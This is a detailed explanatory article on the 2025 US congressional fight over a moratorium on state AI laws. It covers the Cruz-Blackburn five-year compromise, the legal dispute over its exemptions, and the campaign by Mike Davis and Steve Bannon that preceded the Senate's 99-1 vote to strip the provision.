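# Mike Davis, Marsha Blackburn and the collapse of the Cruz AI moratorium compromise

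## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the people who fought over it

The AI moratorium was a provision in the United States' 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Donald Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. The Senate version made it a condition on federal broadband money. Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, then negotiated a five-year pause instead, an agreement that lasted about a day. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, spent the day before that vote campaigning against the Cruz-Blackburn agreement. The Associated Press, in *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State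 AI Laws* (2025), counted him among the many conservatives whose efforts had been eroding support for the provision.

### From a think-tank proposal to the House bill

The idea came from Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington. By 2024 states had begun to legislate on AI. Colorado had just enacted the first comprehensive statute, and its governor, Jared Polis, publicly expressed concern about a patchwork of state rules when he signed it. California was working on a bill for the most capable models. In an essay for R Street, Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period" during which neither the federal government nor the states could create new AI licensing schemes, general AI regulators or open-ended liability for algorithms. One of his models was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which kept states from putting special taxes on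 internet access and online commerce. He thought a pause would show lawmakers which of the feared harms were real. He also conceded that some areas of traditional state authority, such as education, insurance and law enforcement, would need exemptions.

In April 2025, Thierer proposed the moratorium to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). Six weeks later, the committee approved a budget text that included a moratorium. For ten years, it would have barred states, cities and counties, but not federal agencies, from enforcing existing or new laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that the last term covered any process built on machine learning, statistics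 or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

The ban exempted laws that remove obstacles to AI and laws that treat AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job. Before the floor vote, the House reworded the ban to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, and added an exception for criminal penalties. Both changes followed talks with consumer protection groups, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

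Frazier and Thierer took the equal-treatment exception to mean that generally applicable laws, such as a ban on deceptive business practices, would survive. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) found no support for that claim in the bill's text. The same disagreement recurred a month later over the exemptions in the compromise.

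### The case for one national rule

Supporters first pointed to the volume of state legislation. According to Frazier and Thierer, lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. Not all of these bills would become law, but only a few need to pass to cause trouble for a company that sells nationally. Frazier and Thierer cited two pending bills, one in New York and one in Illinois, each with its own reporting duties and outside audits for AI developers. Supporters presented the moratorium as help for small firms, because a start-up may not be able to absorb compliance costs that a large company can.

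They also pointed to China. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the tech industry, told The Texas Tribune that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio argued that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Club for Growth backed the provision, as did White House AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Polis, a Democrat, also favoured a moratorium.

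Supporters wanted to stop the states before Congress had written any rules of its own, and Representative Jay Obernolte of California gave one reason. He said that states with privacy laws felt a "creative ownership" of them and had then obstructed a federal privacy law, and that the same would happen with AI if states built up their own codes first. Blackburn wanted the federal law to come first. At a Senate hearing in May, she said that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive federal law (one that overrides state law on the same matter).

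The historical precedents only partly support the case for the moratorium. Congress has overridden state rules on internet taxes and on airline fares and routes without putting federal ones in their place. Those laws covered narrow subjects, as Weil objected, while the moratorium would have reached privacy, public safety, elections and children's mental health.

### How Senate procedure turned a ban into a grant condition

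An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Weil judged that the moratorium almost certainly could not pass as an ordinary bill. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The Budget Act limits debate on such a bill to 20 hours, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Reconciliation Process*, so the Senate needs no vote to end debate.

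In exchange, everything in the bill must satisfy the Byrd Rule, which the Senate adopted in 1986 at the urging of Robert Byrd of West Virginia. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous" to the budget. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, recommends a ruling, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep a provision that fails. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six tests, two of which threatened the House text. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose.

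A flat ban on enforcing state laws involves no federal spending or revenue. Its supporters could argue that a uniform national market would increase growth and therefore tax receipts, but Weil pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against a rise in the federal minimum wage, which would have affected the budget much more directly. Cruz had acknowledged the risk of a Byrd Rule challenge, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025).

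The rule does allow a provision with no budget effect of its own if it is a necessary term or condition of federal spending, such as a test of who may receive a grant. The House had placed its moratorium beside $500 million for upgrading the Commerce Department's own computer systems, and it was hard to argue that the upgrades required ten years without state AI laws. So on 5 June Cruz, as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a rewritten provision. The $500 million became grants to states for AI infrastructure, and only states that stopped enforcing their AI laws would be eligible. Cruz placed the grants inside the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, an existing $42.45 billion fund for extending high-speed internet. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared this version on 21 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules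 in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025).

The parliamentarian's approval let the provision reach the floor, where any senator could still propose an amendment to remove it during the "vote-a-rama". This long series of amendment votes begins after the 20 hours of debate on a reconciliation bill, and in 2025 it lasted 27 hours. If every Democrat supported an amendment to remove the moratorium, it would need four Republican votes to pass, as Axios noted in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

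### $500 million or $42 billion

Putting the grants inside BEAD started a second dispute, about how much money a state stood to lose. Cruz called the programme voluntary, since a state that did not want a share of the $500 million could ignore the conditions. His office told Broadband Breakfast that the conditions applied "only to the unobligated $500M", meaning money the government had not yet committed to anyone (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that the text held all $42 billion hostage.

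As Cruz said, one subsection limited the moratorium to money committed after the bill became law. But in *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed to another that let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from any state out of compliance, without limiting which funds or how old they could be. A state that accepted a small part of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could therefore lose its whole broadband award. A state that refused the new money ran a smaller risk. If the department took back its old award for another reason, such as poor performance, any replacement would come with the moratorium as a condition. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, drew on this analysis to warn readers that accepting a single dollar of new money would put a state's full award at risk.

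Cantwell thought the moratorium would apply even to states that refused the money. She argued in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that states had not yet passed their awards on to the companies that would lay the cables, and that the text blocked them from doing so until they certified compliance. On her reading, Utah, for example, would have to choose between its $317 million in BEAD money and its law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI.

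She later argued, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, that Lutnick could pressure states into accepting the moratorium. As Commerce Secretary, he had to approve each state's broadband plan. She said he could distribute the $500 million by formula and then reject any plan that left it out, so a state would have to accept both the money and the moratorium or lose its BEAD funding. She was criticizing the five-year compromise but said the same was true of the underlying bill. This argument is weaker than the one about withdrawals because it depends on a prediction about how Lutnick would use his discretion. But he had helped her case on 25 June by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which a grant that states could freely turn down would not do.

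MacDonough also had doubts and reopened her review. Cantwell told reporters on 26 June that MacDonough had asked Cruz to rewrite the provision, as The Hill reported in *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. The next day MacDonough advised that the provision complied as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, and Cruz declared the issue settled. But the lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) wrote in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the 30 June text still did not limit the conditions to that money.

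Cruz's office insisted that day that Cantwell was wrong. But *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reported that his office acknowledged a state taking the new money could have its existing award rescinded. So by either side's account, those states had far more than $500 million at risk. The two offices still disagreed about whether a state could safely refuse the new money.

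Some who wanted a pause also disliked tying it to BEAD funding. In *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD Funding*, the International Center for Law & Economics called this approach a "blunt instrument", though perhaps the least harmful one that Senate procedure allowed.

### The Republicans who objected

Blackburn's objections had a lot to do with Tennessee, which has a large music industry and in 2024 passed the ELVIS Act to protect a person's voice and likeness from unauthorised AI imitation. She had also long sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill on how online platforms treat children. At a press conference with Cantwell on 18 June, she asked what would happen to artists during ten years without enforcement (Senate Commerce Committee, *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*). Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti,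 spoke against the moratorium at the same event.

Josh Hawley of Missouri promised to strip the provision from the bill or introduce another bill to do so. Rand Paul of Kentucky told The Texas Tribune that he would support an amendment to remove it, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin was also opposed. With Blackburn, that made four Republicans, exactly the number needed to pass an amendment if they and all the Democrats voted for it. The moratorium was therefore in trouble before any compromise existed, but winning over Blackburn alone might have saved it.

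The moratorium also faced trouble in the House, where Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia declared herself "100 percent opposed". The House had first passed the bill by a single vote and would have to vote again on whatever the Senate approved.

Even more Republicans in state government opposed the moratorium. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led 17 Republican governors, including Tennessee's, in a letter asking congressional leaders to remove it. Venzke (2025), writing to senators for the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted the governors' plea to let states remain "laboratories of democracy". Forty attorneys general from both parties had also sent a letter to House and Senate leaders. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) describes a separate letter from November 2025, in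 which 36 attorneys general opposed a later attempt at a moratorium.

Davis and his ally Steve Bannon worked from outside government. Bannon, a former Trump aide, hosts *War Room*, the podcast on which Hawley made his promise. Davis founded the Article III Project, which campaigns for conservative judges and against judicial nominees it considers outside the mainstream. He had been Senator Chuck Grassley's chief counsel for nominations on the Judiciary Committee, where he worked on Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, so he knew how to count and win Republican votes in the Senate. He called the House's passage of Trump's bill a "historic and monumental victory". Yet by 25 June he and Bannon had publicly opposed the moratorium. Cantwell's office cited an interview with the two men in its list of opponents, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill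 Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

Cruz had some common ground with Blackburn. That spring he had steered the Take It Down Act into law, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. After a committee hearing on 25 June he called out to her, and they went into a side room for about 20 minutes. Blackburn then came out, told a reporter she didn't do hallway interviews, and walked off.

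## What the five-year compromise said and whether its exemptions would have worked

Axios (2025) reported that, the week of that meeting, Blackburn privately sent Cruz a proposal for a shorter pause that would have exempted certain state laws. On Sunday 29 June the two senators agreed on a version of it, and Blackburn dropped her plan to strip the moratorium from the bill.

Blackburn told Axios that she did not want to "decimate the progress states like Tennessee have made". She was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" from the unintended consequences of AI. She also looked forward to working with him in the coming months on the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, and said it was time to get Trump's bill to his desk. She had secured only the exemption, so much depended on how well the drafters had written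 it.

### What changed in the text

Like Cruz's provision, the compromise would have barred a state that took any of the new $500 million in broadband money from enforcing its laws regulating AI. The pause would now last five years from the day the bill became law, regardless of when a state took the money. The Congressional Record (2025) prints the full text as amendment 2602, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists under Blackburn's name.

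The more important change was to the exemption for generally applicable laws, which cover many kinds of conduct and do not single out AI. Cruz's text of 5 June, reproduced in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), let states impose requirements on AI under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Common law consists of rules that judges have built up case by case, on matters such as negligence and fraud. The compromise added other examples, followed by a condition.

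The new exemption opens with "a generally applicable law or regulation", a term the drafters did not define. It then uses "such as" to introduce examples: laws "pertaining to" unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their identity), and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness".

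"Pertaining to" is broad, since a law only has to concern one of these subjects. "Such as" is more ambiguous. It could mean that Congress was declaring every law on these subjects generally applicable. It could also mean that a child-safety law would be exempt only if it was already generally applicable, in which case the list would not exempt a law written specifically for AI.

The list continues with "any necessary documentation for enforcement" and ends with the common law. Exempt laws may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", to give reasonable effect to their wider aims. Davis attacked this burden clause the next day as a loophole.

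A "disproportionate" burden implies a comparison, but the drafters did not specify with what. A court could compare the burden on AI with the burden on other technologies, in which case almost any law written for AI would fail. If it instead weighed the burden against the law's purpose, a narrow law against voice cloning might pass easily. The clause's mention of a law's "underlying purposes" gives some support to the second approach.

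### The Institute for Law & AI's reading

At 9:55 that Sunday evening, Bullock and Arnold, the Institute for Law & AI lawyers who had already criticised the broadband condition, published an analysis of the new wording. They concluded that it would most likely not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to protect.

Their argument relied on a comma in the official text between "a body of common law" and the burden clause. They took the comma as a strong sign that the clause applies to the whole list. On that reading, a child-safety or likeness law would keep its exemption only if it did not burden AI unduly or disproportionately. Cantwell's release quotes the exemption without the comma, which makes it easier to read the clause as applying only to the common law.

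Bullock and Arnold conceded that courts have trouble with qualifiers at the end of a list, but they thought their reading made more sense. Something as general as the common law is unlikely to put a disproportionate burden on AI, so a condition that applied only to it would have little effect. A statute about AI imitations is much more likely to impose such a burden.

The burden clause at the end of the sentence also supports their case. It refers to the purposes of "the law or regulation", the same words that open the exemption, and that phrase fits the statutes on the list better than it fits a body of common law.

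Bullock and Arnold also warned that the new condition could affect laws nobody had been negotiating over. Some facial recognition and data protection laws might have counted as generally applicable under the earlier wording but could lose their exemption under the new one because they burden AI more than other systems.

The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, made a related objection about the common law in a statement that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Under the ten-year version of 5 June, a state could apply the ordinary law of fraud or negligence to an AI company without meeting any burden test. Under the five-year compromise, the company could argue that doing so was unduly burdensome, so the common law had less protection. This objection holds whichever way a court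 reads the comma, because the common law is the item right next to the burden clause.

### The ELVIS Act as a test

Tennessee's ELVIS Act lets people sue anyone who uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent for advertising, merchandising or fundraising, or who publishes or performs a person's voice or likeness knowing that the person has not authorised it. The Act also covers anyone who supplies "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose primary purpose is producing unauthorised imitations, according to the statutory text in ETO's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* and a summary by the law firm Orrick.

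The compromise's list plainly covers the Act, since it mentions both rights of publicity and the protection of voice and likeness. Whether the Act is generally applicable depends on which part a court looks at.

The advertising provision applies "in any medium, in any manner", according to Orrick. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a voice includes both the actual voice and a simulation of it. A company that hired a human impressionist to imitate a famous singer in an advert could apparently be liable, just like one that used software, so the provision looks like a generally applicable rule.

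The provision on tools is harder to defend. It does not mention AI, but an "algorithm" that exists to imitate people's voices is very likely to be an AI system. Chambers says the provision extends to the developers and platforms that supply voice-cloning tools.

The same division affects the burden clause. Bullock and Arnold wrote that laws like the ELVIS Act "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs", and that AI companies would bear almost all of the effect. This overstates how narrowly the Act is worded, since much of it applies to any medium. It is more plausible as a prediction of who would be affected, particularly by the tool provision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) was a little more cautious, saying the compromise "arguably" still barred states from enforcing laws of this type, because many laws against AI-driven harms necessarily put a disproportionate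 burden on AI.

The tool provision was therefore the part of the Act most at risk. It lets a singer sue the company behind a cloning tool instead of pursuing its users one at a time. A court could also have decided that this one provision disqualified the whole Act, because the compromise exempted a law only if every requirement it placed on AI had a permitted basis.

The Commerce Department could have made these decisions when withdrawing money from states it considered out of compliance. Courts could probably have made them too, in lawsuits brought by companies. Bullock and Arnold pointed out that the moratorium was a plain prohibition on enforcement and did not make the loss of federal money the only penalty. Courts had read similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private parties sue to stop states from enforcing overridden laws.

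A company that expected a state to sue it could have asked a federal court to declare the state law unenforceable, or waited for the lawsuit and raised the moratorium as a defence, as Arnold and Bullock explained. Tennessee could not have settled the matter in advance by pointing to the word "likeness" in the exemption.

The moratorium barred states and their subdivisions from enforcing AI laws, but Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives individuals their own right to sue. A singer's lawsuit might not have needed an exemption if it did not count as enforcement by the state. A company would presumably reply that a Tennessee court enforces state law when it orders the company to pay damages. The drafters did not address whether private lawsuits counted as state enforcement.

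Chambers notes that violating the Act is also a misdemeanour, and a criminal prosecution would have counted as enforcement on any reading. The House version exempted criminal penalties, but the compromise did not.

### Recommendation feeds and chatbots

Child-safety laws would have raised the same problems. For example, a state might restrict the algorithms social media companies use to choose what children see. The moratorium covered automated decision systems, including those that produce recommendations, so it could easily have covered these algorithms.

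The list covers child online safety, so the state would have a good argument for an exemption. It could say that its law applied to every platform children use and targeted harm to them, whatever technology was involved. But Cantwell's office argued in a Senate Commerce Committee release that laws on harmful algorithms necessarily regulate the automated systems behind them. A platform could use this point to claim a disproportionate burden. The result would depend on what the court compared the burden with.

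A law on chatbots would be in a weaker position. Cantwell cited a Minnesota proposal to stop companion chatbot platforms, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, from letting minors use them for "recreational purposes". This clearly concerns child online safety, but it applies only to AI. To save it, Minnesota would have to persuade a court that the list made every child-safety law generally applicable, and then to weigh the burden against the law's purpose, because a comparison with other technologies would count against the law. A New York proposal in the same release would require chatbot companies to give out suicide hotline information. It might not count as a child-safety law, since the release describes no age limit.

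Cantwell also said that the compromise would directly affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies. Her examples included a case against Meta by dozens of state attorneys general, and one against TikTok by the families of children who died attempting viral challenges. Such cases usually rest on consumer-protection law or common-law claims that apply to many products, so they were more likely to qualify for the exemption than a chatbot law was. The companies would still have gained a new argument for dismissal, and courts would have had to spend time on it.

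Some of her other examples were less convincing. She argued that the moratorium would override old state laws on robocalls, including an Arkansas law from 1981. But a machine that only dials numbers and plays a recording does not obviously use AI or make automated decisions in the amendment's sense.

The compromise offered much less protection to laws outside Blackburn's areas of concern. California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data, for example, applies specifically to generative AI and is hard to fit under any item on the list. The bans that San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had passed on using algorithms to set rents are also hard to fit.

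### The argument that the exemptions were strong enough

In the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, Thierer, whose proposal had started the debate, rejected the critics' reading. He argued that the list "clarifies what was already true", because the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws. He counted civil rights law, product recalls and common-law remedies among these, and the compromise simply named a few more.

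He expected trouble from the opposite direction. States would "contort" the exemption, he predicted, to pass laws that regulated AI "without calling it such".

The ELVIS Act shows this worry was reasonable. Its provision on tools covers any "technology, service, or device", but in practice it mostly concerns AI. Other legislatures could draft laws the same way and present them as general.

But a strong burden clause would help to prevent that, since it would let courts look at whom a law actually affects. It would also threaten the ELVIS Act. If courts gave the clause little force, the ELVIS Act would be safer, but states would have the freedom that Thierer feared. He did not explain how the clause could avoid both problems. If he was right that the list merely clarified the old exemption, Blackburn had also won less than she thought, because any law that the old text would have blocked was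 still blocked.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a stronger argument for the deal. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, he thought the exemption had expanded and was therefore more likely to protect Blackburn's laws. He was probably right relative to the 5 June text, which mentioned only the common law. The new version explicitly named voice and likeness, which Tennessee's lawyers could have cited in court.

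Chilson's claim is compatible with most of what Bullock and Arnold wrote, because the compromise could have improved the ELVIS Act's chances in court and still left it more likely than not to lose. But Blackburn had presented the deal as an exemption for these laws, which would be much stronger protection than better odds in a lawsuit.

### Whether states had to prove anything

Many opponents described the burden clause as a burden of proof. A coalition of more than 130 organisations, including Common Sense Media and Encode AI, said that the new language "requires states to prove" that their laws do not burden AI unduly or disproportionately. Cantwell said this duty also fell on school districts, parents and consumers. Axios (2025) repeated the claim about states as fact.

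The text contains no such requirement. The "burden" in the burden clause is the load a law places on AI, and the drafters did not specify who would have to prove how heavy it was. A state that took the new money did have to certify to the Commerce Department that it was complying with the moratorium, but that does not settle who has to produce the evidence in a lawsuit.

A court would have had to decide who had the burden of proof, and ordinary legal principles point both ways. A company that claims federal law overrides a state law normally has to prove it, but a party relying on an exception to a prohibition often has to prove that the exception applies. The critics were therefore predicting how courts might rule, and they could have been right.

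Even with the burden of proof on the companies, states would have had reason to be careful. They could have lost federal broadband money by misjudging the clause, whereas a company would have lost a lawsuit. Some states might therefore have stopped enforcing laws that a court would have upheld.

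## Davis's case against the deal and the campaign of 30 June 2025

Davis called the burden clause a loophole, but his main message was that the moratorium was an "AI amnesty". On Bannon's *War Room*, he urged viewers to call their senators and reject this amnesty for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", the AP reported. Other opponents used the term too. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, said on 30 June that Congress should be encouraging "more oversight, not AI amnesty".

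Davis had already made much of his case on the same show on 23 June, when the moratorium still ran for ten years. In remarks transcribed by the conservative site RedState (2025), he said that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple had been able to crush competitors because they had "antitrust amnesty" and immunity under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Congress granted that immunity when the industry was young and has left most of it in place, so people who dislike the result have some reason to distrust an exemption for another young industry.

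The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, rejected the "amnesty" label. It argued that states could still enforce their laws on fraud, sex crimes, discrimination and other harms, as long as those laws applied to every technology. This was a reasonable defence of Cruz's original text, but the burden clause weakened it. The word "amnesty" was loaded, but it had some basis for laws written specifically about AI, because states would have had to stop enforcing them and Congress had written nothing to replace them.

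### Copyright, censorship and children

On 23 June Davis said that Big Tech's next play was "to steal everyone's copyrights to train their AI machines". RedState used Meta as an example. Company documents showed that employees working on its Llama 3 model thought licensing books would be too slow and expensive, so they got permission to use Library Genesis, a huge database of pirated books. Meta and OpenAI say that such training is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Davis called it "the opposite of fair use".

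The weakness of this argument is that copyright is federal law, and the moratorium applied only to state law. The moratorium would not have made the copying legal or stopped authors from suing Meta. State law does add some protections. California's disclosure rule on training data could help authors find out whether a company had copied their books, and both versions of the moratorium would probably have blocked it. Laws like the ELVIS Act protect a singer's voice, which copyright does not cover. Davis therefore had grounds for saying that creators would lose some protection.

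His complaint about censorship was more closely connected to the bill. Florida and Texas had passed laws that, as he put it, made it harder for platforms to censor conservatives, and he said that under the moratorium AI companies "can just ignore those laws". Platforms use automated systems to rank and remove posts, so the moratorium could have applied to these laws. But "just ignore" was too strong, because a rule against removing posts for their political viewpoint applies equally to human moderators, and either state could therefore have argued that its law was generally applicable.

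The compromise offered Davis little reassurance on this point because its list of examples did not mention political speech. A state law on viewpoint censorship might still have qualified for the exemption, but the state would have had to argue for it without being able to cite a listed example.

Davis said less about how the moratorium would hurt children. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge, July 2025), he told reporter Tina Nguyen that AI "oligarchs" wanted to "harm kids for profit". RedState cited people who had developed delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT, but its main example was a 29-year-old mother. The state proposals on companion chatbots would have supported Davis's argument better, because they addressed children directly and the compromise might well have blocked them.

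### His answer on China

Many of the moratorium's conservative supporters backed it because of China. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that the moratorium "stops blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to Beijing, according to the AP. Fournier, who also worked for an AI start-up, wanted "one set of rules, not 50".

Davis replied that the companies were asking Americans to "steal like China to compete against China". He also accused Google and Meta of doing China's bidding on censorship for years. After the vote, he told Fox Business in *Trump's 'big, beautiful bill' has been handed a major victory* (2025), "We don't need to degrade ourselves like China to outcompete them."

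This is a good answer to the claim that American companies must be free to take copyrighted work because Chinese companies do, but it does not address Fournier's complaint that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. Eric Lucero, a Republican state lawmaker in Minnesota, addressed that complaint more directly when he told the AP that many other industries already cope with different state and local regulations.

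### Preemption with rules, or none at all

Some of Davis's allies objected to the moratorium because they thought the federal government had no right to override the states. Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, called it a violation of state rights. Davis's objection was narrower, judging by what he said six months later.

In December 2025, as the Trump administration worked on another preemption plan, Davis said on *War Room* that a federal law could override state laws if it dealt with what he called the "four Cs": children, conservatives, communities and creators. If it did not, he said, "we'll stop it again", South Shore Press reported in *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. He described the earlier attempts as "total amnesty" with "no federal regulation, no accountability".

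He also accepted part of the industry's case. He said some state laws might require companies to build bias into their algorithms, and he acknowledged the industry's concern about inconsistent rules. He would not have conceded this if he opposed preemption in principle. In 2026 he backed a Blackburn bill that would set national rules, according to her *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*.

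Davis may have found this position easier to take in December, when he had already helped to defeat preemption and the administration was negotiating with him. But it fits what he told Fox in July, that Congress had shown it could not legislate on new technology, while states were "already stepping up to protect children, intellectual property and free expression". That argument supports leaving the states alone only until Congress passes adequate rules.

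Trump's executive order that December used language close to Davis's. It called for a national framework in which "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyright is respected, and communities are safeguarded", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. It also promised action against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws before any such framework existed, the sequence Davis had objected to in June. The Trichordist, a blog on artists' rights, wrote that Davis and Bannon "blasted" the order. According to South Shore Press, Davis was more positive about the wider negotiations and considered the companies' acceptance of the four Cs a major turning point.

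Bannon told Axios that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had twice failed to get "AI Amnesty" into must-pass legislation and was now misleading the president. By then the label had become a problem for supporters of preemption. In *One Rulebook for AI*, Sacks began his reply to critics by saying that preemption was not an "AI amnesty".

### "Worse than the original"

On the morning of 30 June, Davis told Bannon that the compromise was "actually worse than the original". The Consumer Federation of America came to the same conclusion that day in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025). Public Citizen, another consumer group, went less far in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), saying that the new language "fixes nothing".

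The Consumer Federation blamed the burden clause, which it said prohibited any state law that "disproportionately burdens" AI. This description is slightly wrong, because the clause only limited an exemption. Its effect depended on which law a state was trying to enforce.

The compromise was plainly better for laws like California's rule on training data, which it would probably have suspended for five years instead of ten.

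The new burden test, which the AFL-CIO had objected to, could have reversed the outcome of a state's fraud case against an AI company. If the company had won on that point, the state might have lost five years of enforcement that the original version would have allowed. The effect on voice and likeness laws is less clear, because the compromise named them but also required them to meet the test.

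Davis was right only if courts would have used the burden clause against so many general laws that the damage outweighed the benefit of blocking AI laws for five fewer years. Nobody could know on 30 June whether they would. The legal risk he raised was real, but he was much too confident about its size.

The compromise was a greater practical danger to opponents because it looked likely to pass. Nguyen reported that on Monday morning the Republicans seemed to have enough votes, even without Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. Most Democrats appeared to favour removing the provision, according to the Texas Tribune. Opponents also needed four Republicans, and Blackburn's agreement to the deal left them one short.

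### From the 8 a.m. call to Blackburn's withdrawal

Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of that day's *War Room*. "We have to go in hard on this thing," he said. Bannon told Nguyen this was a huge request. He was starting a third long day of covering the budget bill, which gave his audience plenty of other things to press senators about, and he had assumed that Blackburn's agreement settled the matter. He asked Davis, "Is it at that stage?" and Davis said they had to kill it.

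Bannon used his show to get viewers to pressure Republican politicians while they were still deciding, and he had already covered the moratorium. Hawley had been on the show the Tuesday before, the day after Davis's interview. On 30 June, Davis, Bannon and other guests attacked the "AI amnesty" for hours.

Bannon made his own argument from the dispute over broadband money, saying that Cruz's proposal would make Republican states choose between protecting their citizens from AI and getting them rural internet. He told Nguyen that he was "not against AI", only against "completely unregulated AI" controlled by a few people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Sacks.

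Bannon got on a call with Blackburn as soon as Davis went off air that morning. By his account, he told her that his audience loved her and would make as many calls and send as many messages as she needed. "You do what you have to do," he said, "but don't think you have to compromise." Bannon was offering Blackburn political cover from his aggressively pro-Trump show if she broke with Cruz.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reported that Bannon and Davis had started calling Marsha Blackburn's office to change her mind. Her office later disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

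Davis later said of the public campaign that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators" and that they had "lit up" the Senate switchboards all day and all night. The count is his own, and "contacts" could include emails as well as calls.

His figures work out to three contacts per person. If the contacts were spread evenly, each of the 100 senators would have received 90, and about 60 people in each state would have taken part. Over the 20 hours or so between Davis's call to Bannon and the vote, that is four or five an hour per senator. If all the contacts had gone to the 53 Republicans, each would have received about 170. A receptionist would notice that many, particularly if they came close together after a broadcast, but it is not an overwhelming number.

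Demand Progress, a progressive group that also fought the moratorium, claimed that its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about AI policy. That is over thirty times as many as Davis counted, but the total covers several campaigns and does not show how many people wrote or called on 30 June. A Republican senator might still have worried more about 60 *War Room* viewers than about Demand Progress's supporters, because the viewers were much more likely to vote in the next Republican primary.

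By 2 p.m. the deal was in doubt. A Republican-connected tech lobbyist texted The Verge, "Sounds like Sen. Blackburn will be offering an amendment to strip." Thierer said that afternoon the situation seemed to change every couple of hours.

If the lobbyist was right, Blackburn was preparing to leave the deal within six hours of Davis's call to Bannon. Bannon's conversation with her came early enough to influence that decision. Calls that came in that evening and overnight were too late to do so, although they could have influenced other Republicans.

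At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on *War Room* that Blackburn had withdrawn from the deal. A Republican aide told reporters that she still supported it, and for two hours nobody outside her circle could be sure of her position. Bannon said he had spoken to her just before the announcement: "I said it because she told me she was a no."

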